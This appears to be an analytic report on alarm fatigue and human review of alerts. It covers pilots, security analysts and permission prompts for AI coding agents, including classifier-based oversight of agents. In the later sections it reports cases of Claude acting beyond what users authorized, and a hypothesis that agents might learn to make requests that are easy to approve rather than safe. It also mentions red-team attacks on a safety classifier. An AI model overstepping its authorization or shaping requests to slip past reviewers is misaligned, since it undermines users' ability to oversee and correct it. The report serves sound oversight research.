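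The laboratory later tested such an alarm, with a PPV of 0.69. Students answered nearly every alarm and missed fewer dangers than with any of the more sensitive systems, even though the detector itself missed more. On the figures above, answering all 34 alarms at or above the middle threshold would catch 23 bad containers, while students with the sensitive alarm caught about 16. This is direct evidence that lowering an alarm's threshold can lead the people using it to miss more dangers.

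But 30% of containers were bad in these experiments, and participants lost no more points for a missed danger than for a needless repair. When one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the detector in the first section would have to miss between 19 and 40 of every 100 dangers to reach a PPV of 0.69. A likelihood display lets the designer keep the sensitive threshold, so someone with time to check can still look at the warnings.

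The pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* did no better with graded alerts, although the alert levels in their traffic display depended on how close two aircraft would come, not on how likely the alert was to be true. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, nevertheless suggest that air traffic control systems could show how likely two aircraft are to come too close together.

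### A duty to respond to every alert

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision seems possible, issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots are not supposed to judge these advisories for themselves. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so one crew's mistake can undo the other's correct response. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, by the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, states that pilots must follow advisories promptly and accurately. US rules allow exceptions if following one would endanger the flight, or if the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

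Under this rule, a pilot should follow an advisory even if most advisories turn out to be unnecessary, but many pilots do not. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski examined radar data covering nine million flight hours and found that pilots followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or flew in the opposite direction to 58%. Some pilots were just slow to respond. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but even then pilots failed to follow almost a third correctly. Compliance was especially poor for instructions to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30% for these, and that about half of pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed despite a generous margin.

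Pilots report much better compliance than the radar data show. In the survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries said they had not followed 15% of advisories and had responded to 6% in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, gives a figure of 34% for opposite responses in the radar data.

Part of the gap may come from how strictly researchers define compliance. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of test runs. A pilot who climbs slightly too slowly may sincerely report following the instruction. An aircraft that is already climbing when its pilot is told to descend will keep climbing for a moment, which might count as an opposite response on radar.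 Some pilots may also forget their mistakes or not admit them.

Alarm fatigue probably doesn't explain much of this. Advisories are rare, so pilots have little chance to get used to them or be overloaded by them. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the radar study did not investigate pilots' reasons. In the survey, the main reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Like the students in the chemical plant, these pilots trusted a check over the alert. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or may not know that the other crew is maneuvering too.

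Lack of practice is another likely cause. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train for some of the more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend realistic simulator exercises in which pilots don't know that an advisory is coming. Pritchett and Fleming found that training was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Flying the advisory automatically increased full compliance but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

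A rule about responding to alerts also doesn't help if the system is off. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that every day some aircraft fly through central European airspace with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions.

Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow the rest. The reduction matters because a duty to answer every alert is practical only when alerts are rare. A nurse on the children's ward in Philadelphia, with roughly one alarm a minute, would be unable to fulfill that duty.

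## Human review of security alerts and AI agents' actions

Analysts in security operations centers watch an organization's computers for signs of an attack and decide which alerts mean a real intrusion. Their duty to respond to alerts is much like an airline pilot's, but many of them get thousands of alerts a day.

### Alerts in security operations centers

In 2013, hackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool had flagged their malware, and Target's analysts in Bangalore had passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) speculate in *99% False Positives* that the staff in Minneapolis may have distrusted the alarm.

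"99% False Positives: A Qualitative Study of SOC Analysts' Perspectives on Security Alarms" reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security operations centers (SOCs). Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often give false positives. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who added that "we still have to look at them."

Most of that 99% were apparently "benign triggers", which the analysts distinguished from false alarms. In a benign trigger, a rule correctly detects what it was written to detect, but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may look for outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep running. Like most of the heart rate alarms on the children's ward, these alerts are correct but require no action.

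Analysts need local knowledge to recognize these alerts. One learned to check customers' working hours after being misled by a network that went quiet every Friday. Another had a customer that sold a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because those words are also a command for deleting data. The analyst couldn't turn the rule off because real attackers use the same command. Analysts also lost respect for tools that didn't show why they had raised an alert. This suggests that trust depends on how easily analysts can check alerts, as well as how often the alerts are true.

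These interviews recorded the opinions of a few people, mostly in Britain, and didn't measure how analysts respond to alerts. In a more direct test, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations center real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could seldom give a correct justification. If five in six alarms were false, someone who called them all false would score just as well, so the 83% doesn't necessarily show skill.

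The PPV can be far lower than one in six. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115 million alerts that one center received over four years. Only about 0.01% of the center's daily alerts were linked to true attacks, according to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. An analyst who spent a minute on each alert would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to find one linked to a true attack.

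Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. These habits are riskier than similar ones among nurses because an attacker, unlike a medical condition, can learn which alerts people ignore and trigger only those.

Only two of the 20 practitioners in the 2022 survey used machine learning tools. Researchers have since developed many AI systems for screening alerts, and Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of them in detail. One system cut analysts' workload by more than 90%. But few of the studies tested a system in a working center, and most used public datasets or simulations. Ndichu and colleagues also propose measuring fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody investigates and by how far analysts' accuracy falls during a shift, either of which would be better than a questionnaire about strain.

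### Habituation to security warnings

Research on the security warnings shown to ordinary computer users gives the clearest evidence of sensory habituation. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour a day for five consecutive days. Each day they showed the participants 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or zooming in.

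Eye tracking showed that participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Activity in visual areas of the brain also fell as warnings were repeated. Both declines were smaller for warnings that changed, and attention partly recovered overnight.

The participants only had to rate how serious each warning was. None of the warnings turned out to be true or false, so they had no reason to start distrusting them. People who look less at a familiar picture don't necessarily make worse decisions about it.

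Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday they installed and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about 37% of the warnings included a risky permission.

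At first, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the study, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Part of this decline could be due to learned distrust, since students who installed a risky app never lost any photos. Distrust can't easily explain the difference between the groups, though, because a new color doesn't make a warning more believable. Changing the design prevented 21 points of a 32-point decline, so habituation probably caused much of it. The students' responses also recovered after a day or more without warnings, as expected with habituation, but the statistical evidence for that recovery is weak.

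Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

Getting used to ordinary notifications can also make people pay less attention to security warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments that showed this effect. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different response.

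### Permission prompts

AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software partly by running commands on the user's computer. A mistaken command can delete files or send private data to a stranger. In manual mode, the agent therefore shows the user a permission prompt before many actions, and the user can approve or refuse the proposed command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warns that these prompts lead to approval fatigue.

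A permission prompt appears when a command belongs to a category that needs permission, whether or not anything looks wrong. It therefore can't be false the way an alarm can, because an alarm sounds when a detector has found something that looks dangerous. Users can still learn to assume that the next prompt probably doesn't matter, as nurses do with nonactionable alarms.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have required a user's permission, and an automated reviewer refused seven of these, or about 1%. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds, a person would need two hours to read all 720. Even if all seven refusals were justified, that is 17 minutes of reading for each dangerous action. Reading the prompts would save time if an average dangerous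 action took longer than that to repair, but only if the user recognized the danger.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve reflexively, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. If only 1% of prompts are dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99%.

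Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they see. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. A harmless plan may still be the wrong way to do the job, whereas most individual commands are routine steps in work the user has already requested.

Many users avoid prompts, which is better evidence that prompts annoy them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point done this or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Trębacz and colleagues likewise report that frustrated users switch Codex to a mode without restrictions. With prompts off, as with a disabled alarm, even a user who would have noticed a dangerous command has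 no chance to stop it.

Some users who stop approving each step still supervise the agent by interrupting it. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that new users let Claude run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned when to step in, although people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions probably differ from beginners in other ways.

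### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested users' attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one routine prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

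Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including nearly all of those the testers blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance did not decline.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly could have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, and they would have done worse even without fatigue.

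Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the failure. If all testers had performed as well as those who saw the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. More than four in five would still have approved a dangerous command, despite having seen few prompts. Some may already have had approval fatigue from earlier work with agents, and others may not have cared.

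The testers had little reason to care, because the computer and the code weren't theirs. Someone who noticed that a command would delete everything could still approve it to finish the session. A developer with months of work on the machine would presumably look harder, so 13.6% is probably too low for real projects. It may not be far too low, though, because developers at work also want to finish their tasks.

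The testers also lacked a user's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what the user wants. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of its classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what its user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a mistake an attentive user wouldn't make.

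Results from a browser game suggest that people can recognize dangerous commands when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer. The testers approved 86% of commands that Anthropic also describes as clearly dangerous.

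The commands and participants differed, but the gap probably exists mainly because about 34% of the commands in the game were threats and players knew it, whereas such commands are rare at work. Even the game's players found it hard to catch threats without blocking many safe commands. Thirty-five percent caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

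### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published the experiment when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026, which avoids the problem of testers with nothing at stake. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and a model then graded how harmful each one was and whether the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

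Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends that people manually approve actions when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, they use manual approval for work where mistakes can do serious harm, which would make it look worse than it is.

The comparison also includes only flagged sessions, so it can't show which mode is safer without the flagging rate for each mode. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much.

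The experiment is much better evidence, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the testers' lack of interest probably doesn't explain all of it. The experiment supports the claim that the classifier does better than people who click through prompts. It doesn't show that the classifier does better than someone who reads each command carefully, and Anthropic doesn't claim this. Anthropic wrote in its March article that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

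In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He was more skeptical of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, and wanted independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which provides protection even if both the user and the classifier miss a dangerous command.

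### Designing review around the reviewer's attention

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies expect users to oversee agents without giving them a realistic way to do it. Users have to judge each of the agent's actions while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. The paper also argues that users get less practice as the agent does more of the work, so they become worse at spotting its mistakes.

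They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to make requests that are easy to approve rather than safe. This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't show that it has happened. The evidence for declining skill also comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The experiment with paid testers supports the narrower claim that people who approve many routine prompts seldom examine them.

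Several of their remedies would replace many small decisions with a few larger ones. A user could set limits within which the agent works freely, then review a completed piece of work all at once. The high rejection rate for plans partly supports this idea. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent can depart from its plan, so approving the plan can't replace checking the actions that could cause serious harm.

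Other remedies make approval more demanding. The user might have to write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what the approval assumes. If all 720 prompts in OpenAI's example required this extra work, even more users would probably switch prompts off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that prevent overreliance, and suggest asking such questions at high-stakes moments.

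They also recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks. Both should help with fatigue during a session, but the testers approved 83% of dangerous commands even early on, and a break would at best return them to that level. Choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the agent's work might help more, because that person would have less reason to hurry.

Planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them is perhaps the most promising suggestion. It would measure attention much as Anthropic's experiment did, and an organization could give reviewers who miss an error a break or retraining. It would also give reviewers more reason to check each prompt. If 1% of real prompts are dangerous and planted dangerous prompts make up 5% of all prompts, a reviewer should refuse about 6%. However, reviewers would spend time on dangers that don't exist. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that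 an employer could use such monitoring to judge workers' performance.

They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as people did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while the work is under way. The figures on experienced users suggest that some adaptation occurs, but they don't show whether those users interrupt at the right moments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence from real work to settle the question.

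A system could also adjust the number of alerts to how busy the reviewer is. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crews, who monitor security alerts alongside their other duties. The system would estimate the crew's workload from the submarine's depth, recent maneuvers and the number of nearby vessels, and hold back minor alerts at busy times. Conklin, Gao and North have not yet tested their hypothesis that these measurements predict how well people review alerts.

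Auto mode already saves most of the user's attention by asking for approval much less often. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. These prompts give the user much more reason to suspect a problem than ordinary ones do. But if they look like the hundreds the user has approved before, the experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* suggest that the user may approve them out of habit.

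## Adding human checks to a sensitive flag

When Claude Code returns to manual prompts after a series of blocked actions, a person checks a detector's work, as nurses, air traffic controllers and security analysts do all day. How many dangers the person and the detector stop together depends on how many the detector flags, how many of those flags the person reviews, and how often the person then recognizes the danger as real.

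### What one checker can add or remove

Let H be the detector's hit rate, r the share of flags that the person takes up, and v the share of real dangers that the person recognizes after taking up the flag. If a flag has no effect until the person confirms it, the share of dangers stopped is

H × r × v

This assumes that people take up true and false flags equally often. If they take up true flags more often, r should be the share of true flags they take up, which will be higher than the share of all flags they take up.

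None of the three numbers can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed H. A person who may only dismiss flags can therefore reduce how many dangers are caught but never increase it. The check also reduces false actions, which can be worth a few missed dangers if each action means evacuating a building or shutting down a refinery.

A person who may only add flags can raise the catch but never lower it. In this arrangement the system acts on every flag by itself, and the person searches the unflagged cases for dangers that the detector missed. If they find a share s of those, the share of dangers stopped is

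H + (1 − H)s

Having people check the unflagged cases gains very little when the detector is sensitive. The detector in the first section left one danger among 94,906 unflagged cases. Someone who spent ten seconds on each case would need about 264 hours to check them all.

People also search less well when they know that a detector is searching too. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, some with an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89. But an estimate of s from people working without a detector would be much too high.

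In many jobs, people can both dismiss flags and add them. With the sensitive detector, they could dismiss up to 99 real dangers by mistake, but could add only the one that the detector missed.

### Two thresholds compared

A stricter threshold for the same detector might have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. (The bell curves in the first section would give 81% hits, but real scores may overlap more.) This setting flags 70 of the 100 dangers and about 100 safe cases, so its PPV is 41%. The table shows how many dangers people would stop at each setting if they always recognized a danger after taking up its flag (v = 1).

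| What people do with the flags | Sensitive setting (5,094 flags, 99 true) | Strict setting (170 flags, 70 true) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a share equal to the PPV, without checking | 2 | 29 |
| Check up to 500, chosen at random | 10 | 70 |
| Check up to 500, highest scores first | about 86 | 70 |
| Check all of them | 99 | 70 |

Under strict probability matching, r equals the PPV, so the sensitive setting stops about 2 dangers (99 × 0.019) and the strict one about 29 (70 × 0.41), even though the sensitive setting finds more. If people check every flag, the sensitive setting stops more. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students matched only on average when they could not check alarms, and they rarely ignored alarms when they could. Which row of the table applies therefore depends largely on whether people have the means and time to check.

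Five hundred checks are more than enough to cover the flags at the strict setting, but they cover only a tenth of those at the sensitive setting. People choosing at random from the sensitive setting's flags would have to check 71% of them, or about 3,600, to stop as many dangers as 170 checks do at the strict setting.

Checking the highest-scored flags first removes this loss. Lowering the threshold only adds flags with lower scores, so the top 170 flags at the sensitive setting are the same cases that the strict setting flags, and checking them finds the same 70 dangers. The remaining 330 checks can only add to that number. If the scores follow bell curves of unequal width that fit both settings, the top 500 flags contain about 86 dangers.

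A reviewer who has a ranked list and a fixed amount of time should therefore lose nothing from a low threshold, as long as the mostly false flags lower down don't make them careless about the top. But a nurse can't rank an alarm against those that will sound later in the shift. A display with several alarm levels, like those Wiczorek and colleagues tested, is a reasonable substitute, because people can decide which levels to check as the alarms arrive. Ranking also requires an informative score. A security rule that looks for the words "drop table" either matches or doesn't, so all its flags rank equally.

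### Recognizing a danger after looking at it

People often look at a danger without reporting it, particularly when dangers are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

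Wolfe and his colleagues thought that people who keep answering "no" give up each search sooner. Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff proposed in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these people had noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

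| Share of images with a tool | Missed, group without the correction key | Missed before corrections, group with the key | Missed after corrections, group with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, corrections cut the miss rate from 27% to 10%, so people must often have realized their mistake almost immediately. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence doesn't affect misses when people can correct themselves. This is too strong, because people who could correct themselves still missed 10% of the rarest tools and 4% of the common ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real effect.

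The participants also went through 1,400 images at less than three seconds each, which makes hasty keypresses likely. Airport screeners work nearly as fast, at three to five seconds per bag, but radiologists usually take 30 to 90 seconds per scan. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubt that hasty responses explain radiologists' misses. A correction key also only helps if there is a delay between the decision and its consequences. A screener can bring a bag back, but a command a user has approved may already have deleted the files.

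Later research suggests that rarity changes people's judgment as well as their keypresses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell which images contained a target hardly changed. People seem to raise their own threshold, much as a designer raises a detector's, so they miss more targets and make fewer false alarms.

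The real shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies found larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished. The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right, and few jobs provide such immediate feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect extends beyond students to trained radiologists and airport screeners, and to drivers looking for hazards.

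A flag counteracts the low-prevalence effect by raising the share of dangerous cases among those a person sees. In the example, 1 in 1,000 of all cases is dangerous, compared with 1 in 51 of those flagged at the sensitive setting and 2 in 5 at the strict one. The checker should therefore recognize a larger share of the dangerous cases they see with either flag than in an unaided search, and the largest share with the strict flag.

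This reduces the advantage of a low threshold even when people check everything. If checkers missed dangers as often as the participants without a correction key missed tools, they would recognize about 69% of the dangers they check at the sensitive setting and, by interpolation, about 88% at the strict one. They would then stop 68 dangers at the sensitive setting and 62 at the strict one, instead of 99 and 70. With the miss rates of the group that could correct its answers, the figures would be 89 and 66. These results come from a search for pictures of tools and may not apply exactly to intensive care or computer security, but v probably isn't the same at both thresholds.

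Some kinds of danger will also remain rare among the flags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 types of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A security analyst whose true alerts nearly all involve stolen passwords might similarly overlook the one that signals a new kind of attack.

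An organization can raise the prevalence further by planting dangers for the checker to find, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents. The evidence from visual search is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe and others tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. They also increased false alarms, which would fit if the bursts lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target without improving their ability to tell targets from non-targets. In breast screening, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases didn't improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

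### Two or more checkers

The effect of a second checker depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that each takes up a share r of the flags, independently of the other, and always recognizes a danger. If both must confirm a flag before anything happens, a true flag leads to action with probability

r²

If either can escalate it alone, the probability is

1 − (1 − r)²

At r = 0.5, the probabilities are 25% and 75%. If people sometimes fail to recognize a danger, r × v replaces r in both formulas.

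The same reasoning applies to false flags. Suppose each person looks at every flag from the sensitive detector, confirms 80% of the true ones, and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | Dangers stopped, of 100 | False actions |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 79 | 500 |
| Both must confirm | 63 | 50 |
| Either may escalate | 95 | 949 |

Requiring both reviewers to confirm a flag misses 16 more dangers than using one reviewer, but removes nine in ten false actions. Letting either reviewer escalate catches 16 more dangers, but nearly doubles the false actions. A company that adds a second approver as a precaution may therefore make the system less safe if both must approve a flag.

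This assumes that the checkers are independent, which may be untrue even if both work equally hard. If the second person reviews only the flags the first one dismissed, they have to find 20 dangers among about 4,500 flags. At a prevalence of 0.4%, they would probably recognize fewer than 80% of the dangers. They should do better if they review only the flags the first person confirmed, because about 14% of those are true.

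Two people may also overlook the same dangers because those dangers are hard to see. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) tested a related question by showing people the same displays twice. People searched for a letter T among Ls, and they missed 22% of the Ts that stood apart from other letters and 31% of those in crowded clusters. If the display alone determined the misses, people would miss the same Ts both times, but if misses were purely random, missing a T once would not help predict whether they missed it again.

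On a scale from purely random misses (0%) to fully determined ones (100%), the results lay at 20% for the Ts that stood apart and 30% for the crowded ones. At those values, two looks would miss about 8% of the Ts that stood apart and 16% of the crowded ones, compared with about 5% and 10% if misses were purely random. So a second look found most of what the first had missed. But the same person took both looks, with no colleague to rely on.

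People who share a task often put less effort into it, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey looked for this effect among 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. Besides doing two other tasks, participants had 144 chances to check an automatic system's diagnosis against the raw data. Some were solely responsible for these checks. Others shared them with a partner at the next workstation, and the experimenters told them that only the pair's joint performance would count.

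People working alone made an average of 112 full checks, while those with a partner made 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 of the 144 cases, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. Lone participants checked slightly more as the 48 minutes went on, and paired participants slightly less.

Members of pairs each checked fewer cases than people working alone, but their checks overlapped no more than chance would predict. If each member had checked as many cases as a lone participant, two independent checkers would have covered about 137 cases. At the pairs' lower rate, they would have covered about 119, and the pairs actually covered 125. The experiment is also weaker evidence against pairs than it seems, because it had only about nine pairs, and a real gain of 13 checks could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

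The automatic system in that experiment never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that measured how many failures people found. Participants who worked in pairs and expected to be evaluated only as a team each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than individuals.

A 25% drop in effort doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds a share r of failures and each member of a pair independently finds 0.75r, the pair finds more whenever r is below 89%. If the pairs gained nothing, either the lone participants found nearly all of the failures or the members of a pair tended to miss the same ones. A second checker should therefore help more when the first one misses a lot, even if both try less hard.

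Feedback solved the problem in these experiments. When participants in pairs expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and as a team they did better than individuals. An organization could do something similar by recording who checked each flag and telling each person what they missed.

The report by Skitka describes another experiment, apparently the one published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the second person made no difference. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the other instruments were always right, but on average they still missed 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions.

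But these pairs were not really two independent checkers, because only the "pilot" could press the buttons and the "copilot" had 75 multiplication problems to solve while monitoring. Telling students that they must verify every instruction also didn't help, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about the mistakes people typically make with automated aids followed 2.6 of the wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

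If each additional checker makes everyone less careful, adding checkers eventually does harm. Cymek and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed in an argument about nuclear security that each additional person reduced everyone's reliability by about 15%. If one person catches 90% of dangers and each additional person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people, any of whom can escalate alone, would catch 94%, four would catch 91%, and five would catch 83%. The experiments tested only pairs, so they don't show whether effort keeps falling like this as a group grows.

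### People and a classifier judging the same commands

The independence of a person and an automated detector matters just as much. This can be measured in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
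| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16, and would have blocked six or fewer only about once in 500 times. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both the testers and the classifier.

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the tester could overrule the classifier, so that a block required both, they would have stopped only 137, or 13.0%. The same testers, paying the same attention, could therefore raise the classifier's catch rate by about half a percentage point or lower it by 76 points, depending on whether they could overrule it.

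Improving the classifier seems to have achieved more than adding people would. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks used different commands from the experiment, so the comparison is rough.

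The 13.0% is probably far too pessimistic for people who see only flagged commands, because nothing marked the dangerous command for the testers. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. A user who reviewed only the flags would see about 109 commands, nine of them dangerous. Dangerous commands would make up 8% of those the user reviewed instead of 0.1%, and there would be 99% fewer prompts to cause fatigue.

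Flagged commands can also be rare enough to stand out. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions include a block by the classifier. A prompt could explain why the classifier flagged the command, which would give the user something specific to check. For these reasons, people would probably examine flagged commands more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. Users might also accept mistaken blocks, just as Skitka's students often followed an aid's wrong instructions without checking them.

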